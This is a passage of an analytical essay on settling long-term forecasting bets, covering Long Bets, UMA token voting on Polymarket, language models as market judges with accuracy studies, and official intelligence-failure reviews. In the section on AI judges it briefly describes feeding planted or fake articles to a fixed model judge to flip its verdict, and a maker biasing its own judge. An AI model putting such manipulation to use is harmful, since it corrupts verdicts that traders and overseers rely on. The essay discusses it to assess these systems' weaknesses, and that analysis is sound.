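In 2017, Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the psychologist Steven Pinker also made a bet with a number and a deadline. Rees bet $400 that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would claim a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin by 31 December 2020. He defined "bioerror" as an accident with the same effect as a terror attack, according to a quotation posted by mk, a commenter on the forum Hubski who thought Rees had won. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in six months, so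 the winner depended on whether the virus came from a laboratory, and the terms included no way to establish that.

The deadline passed without a settlement, UnHerd reported. In June 2021, Rees (2021) considered in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men and co-author of a book on the origin of Covid-19, reported that one of them would pay at the end of the year. He expected Rees to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. If the Foundation has since ruled, its decision has attracted little attention, although Long Bets promises to announce and discuss every outcome in public.

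A standard of proof would have helped more than a tighter definition. Suppose the judges think there is a 40 percent chance that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Pinker wins if Rees has to show that an escape is more likely than not. If the stakes could be divided by probability, Rees's charity would get 40 percent, but Long Bets allows only a win or a loss. The terms should also have specified who wins if the cause is still unknown after, say, five years. A bet on whether AI will cause a disaster needs the same provisions, because investigators could agree on the damage but disagree for years about whether an AI system was responsible.

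A bettor may have good reason not to want a finding, even one that would win money for charity. According to Ridley, Rees feared that naming a villain for the pandemic would aggravate relations between the United States and China.

### What a long bet costs

Long Bets co-founder Kevin Kelly wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the site's purpose is to make people responsible for their predictions and encourage long-term thinking. The site has serious flaws as a way to raise money for charity or to find out what people believe.

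The bettors put up equal stakes, which the site invests until the bet ends. The winner's charity gets both stakes and half of the investment income, and the Foundation keeps the other half. The engineer Jeff Kaufman notes in *Long Term Bets* that the Foundation's share helps pay for someone to review the terms and resolve disagreements. The Foundation earns the same whoever wins, which helps protect against bias, but it earns more the longer a bet stays open.

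Long bets cost a lot compared with investing the stake for charity. Kaufman's *long bets by confidence level* gives the example of two people who bet $1,000 each for ten years at a 7 percent return. The winner's charity receives about $2,967, but either person could have put the $1,000 in a charitable investment account at the same return and had $1,967 to give away without having to win. To come out ahead on average, a bettor needs to be at least 66 percent sure of winning. Over the 27 years of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, the same assumptions raise that to 86 percent. Even two people who disagreed strongly, putting the chance of a pass at 30 and 70 percent, would do better not to bet, because each would be only 70 percent sure of winning.

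A cautious investment fund further weakens the incentive to bet. If the bettors' share of the returns is only 3 percent a year and the stock market returns 7, then after about 18 years even a bettor who is certain to win would raise more for charity by investing the stake in the market instead. Buffett and Seides put their stakes into a government bond, and later into shares of Buffett's own company, rather than leaving them with Long Bets.

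This probably helps explain why so few people use the site. By February 2017, almost 15 years after its launch, it had registered 29 bets, and nine had finished. Nobody seems to have complained that the Foundation misjudged any of them, but nine bets is a short record for an institution that may have to rule on machine intelligence. Many of the open predictions were too vague to judge or had already expired.

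Even odds also reveal little about what the bettors think. Leaving aside the cost of locking up the money, Kapor could have made the same bet whether he thought a machine had a 49 percent chance of passing or a 1 percent chance. Forecasters can avoid both problems by using the bet's terms without staking money, as they do on the Metaculus question about the wager. Anyone can give a probability there and change it as models improve, while relying on the test that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on in 2002.

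## Votes by token holders: how crypto prediction markets settle disputes

Crypto prediction markets try to do without a foundation like the one behind Long Bets, which has to survive and stay honest for as long as the bets last. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If traders keep disputing the outcome, owners of a digital token called UMA vote on it. These voters have plenty of cases, unlike the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, which struggled to find them. In April 2026 they settled 230 contracts with a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg figures that Outlook Money reported.

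Supporters point out that committee members can be bribed or threatened and will eventually retire or die, whereas token holders are a changing group that anyone can join by buying tokens. Anyone who votes with the losing side pays a penalty. The votes are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger, so outsiders can check how each account voted. UMA, the project behind the token, grants that someone could corrupt any such system "for a price", but aims to make the price higher than the profit. *The Economics of Truth* (2025), published by UMA, reports that 98.6 percent of UMA's resolutions had gone undisputed.

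### From a proposed answer to a vote

The software that pays out bets on a blockchain can't check real-world events by itself, so it needs an oracle, a mechanism that reports what happened. Polymarket and UMA's *FAQs* describe the process as follows.

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposer gets the bond back with a reward if the answer stands, and loses it if the answer is wrong or premature.
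2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A first dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, the question goes to the token holders.
4. For a day or two, people post evidence and argue on the chat platform Discord.
5. Holders who have staked tokens, meaning deposited them as security, get 24 hours to submit a coded vote that others can't read and another 24 to reveal it. Each token counts as one vote. Voters can also answer that the proposal came too early.
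6. An answer wins if holders of at least 65 percent of all staked tokens choose it and at least five million tokens take part. Otherwise the vote moves to another round. After several failed rounds, the question can be deleted without an answer.
7. Holders who chose a losing answer or missed the vote lose 0.1 percent of their stake, which goes to those who chose the winning one.

Kleros, a similar system, draws a jury for each case instead of polling every token holder. Hochgürtel explains in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that would-be jurors stake tokens in a specialised sub-court, and that a larger stake gives a better chance of selection. Jurors in the majority share what the minority loses. In *SoK*, a survey of crypto prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) see merit in polling only some voters and in drawing larger panels on appeal. Larger appeal panels make a verdict more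 expensive to control, but only in cases that people keep appealing.

Augur, unlike UMA, has a last resort for a serious enough dispute. Its token splits into rival versions, one for each answer, and holders have to choose between them. The project's white paper, *Augur* (2015), argues that nobody will trade on a market they expect to resolve falsely, so the false versions will become worthless and holders will choose the true one. An honest minority can therefore move to the true version even if a corrupt majority wins the vote. The split only helps if traders can agree afterwards on what was true.

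### What it costs to buy a false verdict

UMA's security condition is that corrupting a vote must cost more than it earns. The penalty for a wrong vote, 0.1 percent of the voter's stake, adds little to that cost. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, a voter with 100,000 staked tokens had about $51,000 at stake and would have lost about $51 for a wrong vote. If a false verdict would earn her $10,000 on Polymarket, lying is profitable on average if her vote has more than about a 0.5 percent chance of deciding the result. The penalties become large only for someone who votes wrongly in hundreds of disputes a year.

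The token's price is supposed to be the main deterrent against dishonest votes. If holders of 65 percent of the stake voted for a false answer, UMA expects the token would lose much of its value over the following week. Voters can't withdraw their stake for a week, so the attackers would still own their tokens when the price fell.

Whether such an attack is profitable depends on how far the token's price falls, as a rough example shows. At 51 cents each, all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, so there were about 90 million of them. Suppose holders have staked 24 million, roughly what figures from 2025 imply. A winning coalition then needs 15.6 million tokens, worth about $8 million. Suppose its members have also bought five million Polymarket shares at 10 cents each, betting on an outcome that everyone knows is false. If they vote it through, they make a profit of $4.5 million on the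 shares. They still come out about $500,000 ahead if the scandal halves the token's price, but lose about $3.5 million overall if the token becomes worthless.

An outsider would have to spend more. Newly staked tokens increase the total staked, so a newcomer would need about 45 million tokens to hold 65 percent of it. That is half the supply and would cost about $23 million even if the buying didn't push up the price. UMA's *FAQs* assume an attacker like this, who must first acquire 65 percent of all tokens. The largest holders already own their tokens, and they could cheat in several markets at once while taking the loss from the fall in price only once.

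To judge the danger of a false verdict, one can compare the total value of UMA's token with the money that would change hands because of that verdict, plus anything people stand to gain from it outside the market. UMA has no way of measuring those outside gains. Critics sometimes use the disputed market's trading volume instead, which exaggerates the danger because each resale of a share adds to the volume.

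### Voters who have bets

Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets, or blockchain accounts, controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes and that the top 13 held more than 65 percent, enough to pass any verdict. Any group with more than 35 percent of the stake can block a verdict, so the top five could probably do so together. But wallets don't match people one to one, because one person can own several wallets and one wallet can vote for many owners. The service UMA.rocks, for example, pays holders who delegate their votes to it.

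Three news organisations, including the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, examined the voters in May 2026. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of the tokens voted on Polymarket disputes over three years. *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (Cross) quotes a passage saying that these wallets had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position".

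Barron's reported the highest rate of conflict. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, describes a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them (72 percent), some voters had active bets on the market, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. With a sample of 50, chance can't explain why this rate is so far above the Journal's one in five. The two newsrooms probably linked wallets to bettors differently, though conflicts may also have become more common.

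UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket pointed to the penalties for incorrect votes, which look like a weak deterrent to a voter with a large bet. Lambur's reply is stronger, because a conflict of interest doesn't damage a verdict that would have been the same without it. But his reply covers only the markets Barron's sampled, and such votes could still decide a close dispute in the future.

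The perfect match between bets and votes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who studies a question and concludes that the answer is no can honestly both bet on no and vote for it. If she changes her mind, she can sell her shares before voting, since trading continues throughout. Honest and dishonest voters would therefore have similar records. A better test would be to check whether voters with bets voted differently from voters without bets in the same disputes.

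A prominent voter known as Scout, whom UMA.rocks had removed over allegations of market manipulation, defended the practice. Scout told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout has a point, since few people will read the small print of an obscure contract for a share of a 0.1 percent penalty. But the usual way to get knowledgeable judges with no bet on the case is to appoint and pay them, which token voting was designed to avoid.

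Reporters could match votes to bets because both are recorded on a public blockchain, whereas the investments of a committee's members are usually private.

Polymarket said that only 0.21 percent of its markets went to a vote in the year before the Barron's article. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year, so the total must have been close to a million markets. Most of these presumably had obvious answers, so the low dispute rate is weak evidence of how well the system handles hard questions. Those questions can involve large sums. In June 2026, a $345 million market depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

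### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. He usually appeared in military-style clothes. That June he wore a single-breasted jacket with patch pockets on the chest and matching trousers, and the press disagreed on whether the outfit was a suit.

The first answer in the Zelensky suit market, on 1 July, was yes. After nine days and several disputes by traders, the final answer was no, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Total trading volume reached $242 million, with more than 57 percent of it in the last six days, when nothing Zelensky wore could affect the result and traders were betting on how the token holders would vote.

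Losing traders accused large UMA holders of manipulating the vote. The traders said enough reputable outlets had called the outfit a suit to meet the market's standard of credible reporting. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and Lambur called the accusations meritless. The no vote was consistent with UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. Both answers were defensible because the market didn't specify which meaning counted. The voters gave no reasons for their verdict, so nobody can tell whether the winning side followed everyday usage, the May ruling or its own bets. The only lesson for people writing new questions about clothing was to define the garment. Polymarket seems to have applied that lesson when it later ran a market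 on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug, since the rules included a paragraph defining a hug.

### Voting for what others will vote for

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate without talking often settle on whatever option stands out. Two people who have to find each other in New York might both go to Times Square at noon. *Extending the economic guarantees of a Schellingcoin oracle* recounts that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied the idea to oracles in a 2014 paper on what he called SchellingCoin. If everyone earns money by matching the majority and can see the facts, the truth is the natural answer to choose.

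Voters gain by choosing the winning answer, whether or not it is true. Suppose a voter gains g for choosing the winning answer and loses l for choosing the other, and believes that yes will win with probability q. Voting yes is worth qg − (1 − q)l on average, and voting no is worth (1 − q)g − ql. The difference is (2q − 1)(g + l), so she does better on average by voting yes whenever q is above one half. Her own estimate of whether yes is true matters only if it helps her predict the other votes.

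Rewarding voters for matching the majority helps a great deal when the question is who won a football match. In the suit case, a voter might have been 70 percent sure that the outfit was a suit but 80 percent sure that the others would repeat May's "no" ruling, so she would have expected to earn more by voting no.

Hochgürtel argues that most disputed cases have no obvious answer, because parties who can see how a case will end tend to settle it themselves. When an answer does stand out, it may reflect a shared prejudice or a mistake, and Hochgürtel calls such an answer a phony focal point. Voters who expect others to choose that answer have a reason to choose it too. Hochgürtel concludes that these voters are predicting a decision rather than judging a case.

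The objection is strong for questions of fact but weaker for questions about the meaning of a word, where common usage is a large part of the answer. A voter who predicts that others won't call the outfit a suit has learned something relevant about the word "suit". But the system rewards her for predicting how UMA holders, weighted by wealth, use the word, rather than how English speakers in general use it.

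Agreement among UMA voters can grow considerably between rounds. In the year before the proposal *Increase SPAT to 65%*, which raised the winning threshold from 50 to 65 percent of staked tokens, 14 votes failed in the first round, where the leading answer averaged 45 percent of the stake. In the second round, 13 of the 14 passed, with an average of 77 percent. The proposal treats this as a sign that extra time leads voters to a stronger consensus. But second-round voters also knew which answer had led in the first, so the increase could also be explained by voters joining that side to avoid a penalty.

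The secret ballot doesn't prevent this kind of following if voters announce their choices. In March 2026, Polymarket had a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a voter with about a tenth of the voting power announced a yes on Discord. The implied chance of a yes rose as high as 96.5 percent without any fresh news. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved no.

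### Polymarket's growing role

The Trump–Xi case undermines the claim that nobody appoints the judge. Polymarket can publish clarifications of a market's rules after trading has begun. Its documentation forbids clarifications that change the "fundamental intent of the question", but Polymarket decides what that intent is. The blog post *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* describes a market on the release of a suicide note attributed to Jeffrey Epstein. Token holders switched from yes to no on the same evidence after Polymarket told them that nobody had directly authenticated the note. Traders made a similar complaint about a clarification in a dispute over a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy. Polymarket also once refunded traders because it thought the token holders had decided wrongly.

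In August 2025, UMA voted to let only approved parties propose answers on Polymarket, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Polymarket and UMA's developers also planned to improve or replace the voting system, but by May 2026 that work was "on pause", according to Eigen Labs, a company that had been helping with it. In July, a lawsuit alleged that the resolution process was open to manipulation, according to Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026).

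The technical changes later in 2026 gave administrators more control. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited a new UMA contract for the second version of Polymarket's software. UMA's own team opens each question on the oracle, and an approved party has to confirm the settlement. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve a market if the oracle gets stuck. The software doesn't limit how long a question can stay unresolved. Polymarket now uses a data feed to automatically settle simple bets on whether a price will rise or fall. According to its documentation in late November, other markets still went to UMA's token holders after a second dispute.

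These changes may well produce better verdicts, since a company that wants to keep its customers has reason to avoid absurd ones. But they make the system look more like the one at its rival Kalshi, which rules on its own markets. They also weaken the original argument that the process can't be captured because nobody is in charge.

### A vague AI question in 2046

Suppose a market opened today on whether AI will have "transformed the world economy" by 2046, and traders disputed the result. Growth might have doubled in some countries and hardly changed in others. With no obvious answer, voters would look for a signal of how others were likely to vote, perhaps a famous announcement by an AI company, a ruling on an earlier question or the latest market price. A large majority could then agree on an answer without ever considering what "transformed" meant.

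Nobody can calculate today what it would cost to corrupt that vote. UMA's token peaked at $33.77 in February 2021 and had fallen 98 percent by May 2026. An estimate of the cost of buying a verdict in 2026 based on that peak price would have been about 66 times too high, and a question about AI might take four times as long to settle.

The profit from corrupting a vote might also come from outside the market. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave legal weight to a declaration that AGI existed. If a future contract or law relied on a token vote, a company with billions at stake could treat $23 million of tokens as a minor expense, even if the market itself held only a few thousand dollars.

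Token voting solves part of the succession problem, because new holders replace old ones without anyone appointing them. But the rules have changed repeatedly. UMA rebuilt its voting system in 2023 and has since raised the winning threshold, restricted who can propose answers on Polymarket and replaced the software that connects it to Polymarket. A forecaster in 2026 would be predicting how unknown voters would decide in 2046 under unknown rules. Those voters would qualify by owning the token, even if they didn't understand AI or know what the question's author had meant by "transformed".

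## Language models as judges

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto in January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, suggested that a market should name a particular language model as its judge on the day it opens. Everyone could then inspect the judge in advance, which isn't possible with UMA's future voters.

The publisher, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has an interest in the idea. It backs Gensyn, which in April 2026 launched Delphi, a platform where AI models settle every market, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises blockchain projects.

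### Fixing the judge in advance

Under Hall's proposal, whoever opens a market specifies the exact model version and prompt, and the sources the model may consult. A blockchain stores these choices so that nobody can change them later. Traders can read them before deciding whether to bet. When it is time to settle the question, the platform runs that model with that prompt, and the answer decides who gets paid.

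Nobody can bribe the model, it owns no tokens, and the platform can't issue a clarification halfway through. Hall grants that models make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for known tendencies: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Predictability may make the bet fair without making the price a useful forecast. If traders know that a model interprets "transformed the world economy" generously, the market price will reflect the chance of a generous interpretation. Hall himself criticises existing markets because their prices mix the probability of the event with guesses about the ruling.

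Choosing a model's sources in advance also carries a risk. Hall describes a prediction market on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model limited to that website would have made the same mistake. Hall recommends using several independent sources, which also makes it harder to sway the model with planted stories.

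Openness also helps attackers, because anyone with a copy of the judge could privately test thousands of fake articles on it, then publish only the one that changed the verdict. Nobody can run such tests on a human panel.

Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes the two kinds of AI judge that Delphi offers. Cloud models such as GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 can search the internet for evidence, but nobody can rerun their decisions exactly. The other kind uses open models in a controlled software environment, so anyone can rerun the decisions, but the market's creator has to find the evidence and paste it into the prompt. A rerun can't detect an error in that evidence. If the question is whether oil will exceed $120 a barrel, and the creator enters $127 when the price was $107, a rerun will produce the same wrong answer.

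The creator also keeps a position in the market, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, so the person who supplies the evidence may gain from the answer. Traders can catch a false oil price by looking it up, but on a vague question about AI, the creator could influence the verdict by choosing which true documents to include.

### Keeping a judge for twenty years

A stored model can be kept unchanged and has no bets on the outcome, so it seems well suited to judging questions that won't be settled for decades. It may also preserve the question's original meaning. A model trained in 2026 reflects how people used "AGI" that year, whereas a human judge in 2046 will have to set aside twenty years of later usage.

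But the model's knowledge would stop in 2026 as well, so it would have to assess companies, products and statistics that appeared later. Organisers could supply a briefing, but whoever wrote it would have some control over the verdict. The list of permitted sources would become outdated too. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, doubt that any fixed definition of a credible source will last. The old model might also be easily fooled by forgeries made with the AI of 2046.

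To keep a model available for decades, organisers would need either downloadable weights or a promise from the company that makes it, since the strongest models run on their makers' servers. They would also have to preserve the software that runs it. Even then, the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* explains that chips do many calculations at once, and small differences in their order can add up. The company EigenAI reported identical outputs in 10,000 test runs, but its method requires identical chips and special mathematical software. Gensyn says its system gives identical results on different hardware.

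A panel may not need a model that gives the same answer on every run. Its charter could instead require running the model 101 times and using the majority answer. If a model answers yes in 60 percent of runs, the majority of 101 independent runs will be yes about 98 percent of the time. This removes most of the randomness, but it doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently.

Hall's argument that a model has no financial stake is weaker when the question concerns its maker. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI was the first company to build AGI. OpenAI could have trained its model, deliberately or not, to favour its products, and a rival's model might be biased against them. Locking the model prevents later tampering but preserves any bias it already has. The cloud models that Gensyn names all come from companies with an interest in such a question.

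The experiments so far cover questions that resolved within months or a few years, so they don't show how well a model would judge questions after twenty years. Organisers could start to find out by giving a model from 2023 the evidence on questions that resolved in 2026.

### Accuracy on routine questions

Vass and colleagues tested an early AI judge for Chainlink, a company that sells oracle services. They used GPT-4o to resolve 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each from a market with more than $100,000 in trading. The model was right on 89.3 percent of all outcomes, 99.7 percent of those in sports and 84.3 percent of those in politics. It had trouble with dates and with counting events over time, such as Elon Musk's tweets about Dogecoin in a month.

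*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that UMA's own Truth Bot was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for answers that people proposed. Many of the bot's errors came from answering before the deadline. On sports and asset prices, it was right 99.3 percent of the time.

A later system did better on a wider range of subjects. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, and one running Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 on which they disagreed.

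An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. In two cases the agents had given the wrong yes or no, and in two they had answered a question they should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. The estimate is above 4 percent because they began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, which gives (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2).

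That is impressive, because the expert took an average of 13 minutes per question and would have needed about 325 hours for the full set. But Bosse and colleagues had kept only questions that another AI agent rated "very certainly" resolvable by machine, and few of the important questions about AI would pass that filter. The questions they kept also all fell due within about three months.

The missed annulments are more worrying for a panel on AI milestones than the wrong answers. The expert thought three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, and the system caught only one of them. On their own, the Gemini agents wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. They also struggled to establish that an obscure event had not happened, since finding no news of it proves little.

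### Agreement with UMA

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on harder cases, 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and that later resolved. They told each model to search the web only for information from before UMA's decision, asked it three times, and took its majority answer.

DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final resolution in 232 markets, or 89.58 percent. Qwen Max matched it in 231 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 228, so the order of the top three means little. A version of GPT-4o with built-in search scored lowest, at 71.43 percent. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96 percent of markets, compared with 64 percent for the standard GPT-4o.

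These figures measure agreement with UMA, which isn't the same as accuracy. A model that called Zelensky's outfit a suit would have been marked wrong, though that answer was defensible. If UMA was wrong in 10 percent of these markets, DeepSeek's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80 percent, if every disagreement came where UMA was right, to almost 100 percent, if nearly all of them came where UMA was wrong.

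The models may also have had help. Wen and colleagues relied on a prompt to keep them away from later information, so a model could have come across the ruling. Even a model that followed the prompt could have looked at the market price, which late in a dispute largely reflects how traders expect token holders to vote. Many of the cases may have been fairly easy too, because the sample includes markets with a single dispute, which may never have reached a vote.

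In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from a market's rules whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, from Hall's Free Systems project, reports more success. The researchers had a model grade the wording of 10,000 contracts for ten kinds of flaw, then trained a statistical model on those grades and the record of past disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the statistical model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The grading model may have memorized some famous disputes, but this kind of check is cheap to run and can be done while the wording can still be fixed.

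### Votes and debates among models

A panel of several models might be more reliable than a single model. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, using models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. For each question, every model read the same web sources, up to ten, and answered yes or no with a confidence score. A judge that always answered no would have been right on 59 percent of the questions.

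The best single model was right on 82.42 percent of the questions. A majority vote of the three models reached 82.93 percent, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.43 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time, by the formula used earlier for three Turing-test judges, 3p² − 2p³. The gain was small because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

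Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy in this debate version was only about 76 percent, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. The study's figures don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading the others' arguments, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two answers, but the debate version got 80 fewer questions right than the independent vote.

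Most of the loss in accuracy must have occurred before the debate began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80 percent of the time in the debate version and 88 percent in the independent one, although they had the same evidence. A difference in the prompts might explain this. Where the models disagreed at first, their answers after debate were right only 54 percent of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that debate does much harm, but no reason to use it.

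Agreement between independent models was a much better sign of which answers to trust. The table shows how often the majority was right. "High" means an average confidence above the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Confidence | Questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agree | Lower | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Two against one | Lower | 165 | 58.18% |

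A platform could let the models settle the first group and send the rest to people. In a batch of 1,000 similar questions, the models would settle about 474 and get about ten of those wrong. The models' majority would have been right on only about 70 percent of the questions sent to people.

Checking for disagreement still misses many errors, since the models were unanimous on 114 of the majority vote's 203 wrong answers. All three were asked, for example, whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and the models answered no because they saw no report of it happening. Kota's system forced them to choose yes or no, and he suggests letting models abstain when there is too little evidence.

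### Which cases to leave to people

These results support using models to judge routine facts, such as a match result, a published statistic or whether a company released a product by a certain date. The models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, so current error rates are probably lower. But better reasoning won't help if the crucial document is missing or somebody planted a false one. If all the models read the same false document, they may well give the same wrong answer.

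Organisers can reduce that risk by having each model do its own search and by asking people to check a random sample of the unanimous answers. Checking 100 answers at 13 minutes each would take about 22 hours.

Most questions about AI milestones should go to people. The independent vote was right on more than 90 percent of Kota's questions about sports and elections, but on only 58 percent of those about companies and six of the ten about science and technology. A question about when AI began to do most software engineering would probably be harder still. Models could look up METR's measurements, extract figures from company filings and flag conflicts between them, while human panelists decide what the evidence shows.

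## Reviewing the reasoning: intelligence estimates and climate projections

Whether a forecast turns out right does not prove whether the forecaster reasoned well. Governments have sometimes appointed people to review the files behind a failed intelligence estimate and judge how analysts reached it. Climate scientists have similarly tested old computer models by checking whether a projection failed because the model simulated the climate incorrectly or because its makers assumed the wrong emissions.

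The best argument for reviewing the reasoning is that a forecast's working papers contain far more evidence about its quality than a single outcome does. A reviewer can see which reports the forecasters relied on, which they rejected and how sure they were at each stage. Reviewers can also start before anyone knows the outcome, which helps with a question about 2100.

### Three official reviews

In 1978 protests in Iran grew into a revolution, and the Shah, an American ally who had ruled for 37 years, fled the following January. In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) examined why the CIA's analysts had expected him to stay in power. Robert Jervis, a political scientist then consulting for the agency, wrote most of the review, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

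Two later reviews concern Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 after telling the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors then found no significant stocks. Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, set up a Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. It published the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. It published its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

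| | Iran review | Butler Review | Silberman–Robb Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | The CIA's National Foreign Assessment Center, which had produced the analysis | The British prime minister | The American president |
| Members | Robert Jervis and John Devlin | Butler, another retired senior civil servant, a field marshal and two members of Parliament | Nine people, among them judges, a serving senator, university presidents and former intelligence officials |
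| Access | The information the Center had at the time | All intelligence reports and relevant government papers, plus 47 witnesses | Every document behind the Iraq judgments, including items from the president's daily briefs, plus hundreds of interviews |
| Question | What analysts inferred, or could have inferred, about the Shah's prospects | How accurate the intelligence was, and how it compared with the government's use of it and with later findings | Why the pre-war judgments differed so much from what inspectors found |

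Devlin and Jervis separated several meanings of "intelligence failure". The analysts had plainly failed to predict the revolution, and had missed signs in the summer of 1978 that the Shah was in serious trouble. It was much harder to say whether they had misread the evidence in ways their readers could fairly expect them to avoid, and the reviewers gave no short answer.

The analysts had little evidence. American officials had few contacts with the Shah's opponents, and nobody had asked ordinary protesters what they wanted. The reviewers thought the analysts could hardly have grasped the danger much before September 1978, and weren't surprised that it took them until early November.

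Devlin and Jervis still criticised the reasoning. The forecast that the Shah would survive rested partly on a belief that he would use force if the unrest became serious. Almost nothing short of a revolution could disprove this, because if he held back today he could still crack down tomorrow. His restraint even seemed to show that the situation wasn't serious yet. Devlin and Jervis thought the analysts should have told readers that evidence against this belief would probably arrive very late, and that this limited how confident anyone could be. The analysts had also spent much of their time summarising the latest events for a daily bulletin, and in more than a year they had not produced one paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown.

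Devlin and Jervis gave people little credit just for being right. Those who had long thought the Shah was weak took the protests seriously, while those who thought he was strong and had done Iran good expected him to survive them. The reviewers suspected that the pessimists had wrongly predicted his downfall several times before. Counting only correct answers would have rewarded them for holding a fixed opinion until it turned out to be right.

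The Committee of Privy Counsellors had a more systematic method. It started with the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that draws up Britain's agreed estimates. It then had the intelligence agencies list all the reports behind them, including those that analysts had rejected. Butler and his colleagues could therefore check separately whether the reports were sound, whether the assessments followed from them, and how the government had used the assessments.

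Butler's committee found different faults at each stage. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had withdrawn all the reports of one main source as unreliable, and important reports through another were open to doubt. Two sources it still trusted had been less alarming than the rest about chemical and biological weapons. Officials had mostly reported the material correctly in their assessments, but they had tended to overreact to earlier mistakes, so worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become the accepted view. The dossier the government published in September 2002 left out warnings about how little intelligence there was. The committee was also surprised that nobody had re-examined the evidence in early 2003, when United Nations inspectors kept finding very little.

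The committee reached these conclusions before the final report on the search for weapons came out, and it thought it would be "rash" to say that none would ever be found. It could still identify bad sources and missing caveats, because these would have been faults even if weapons had been found later.

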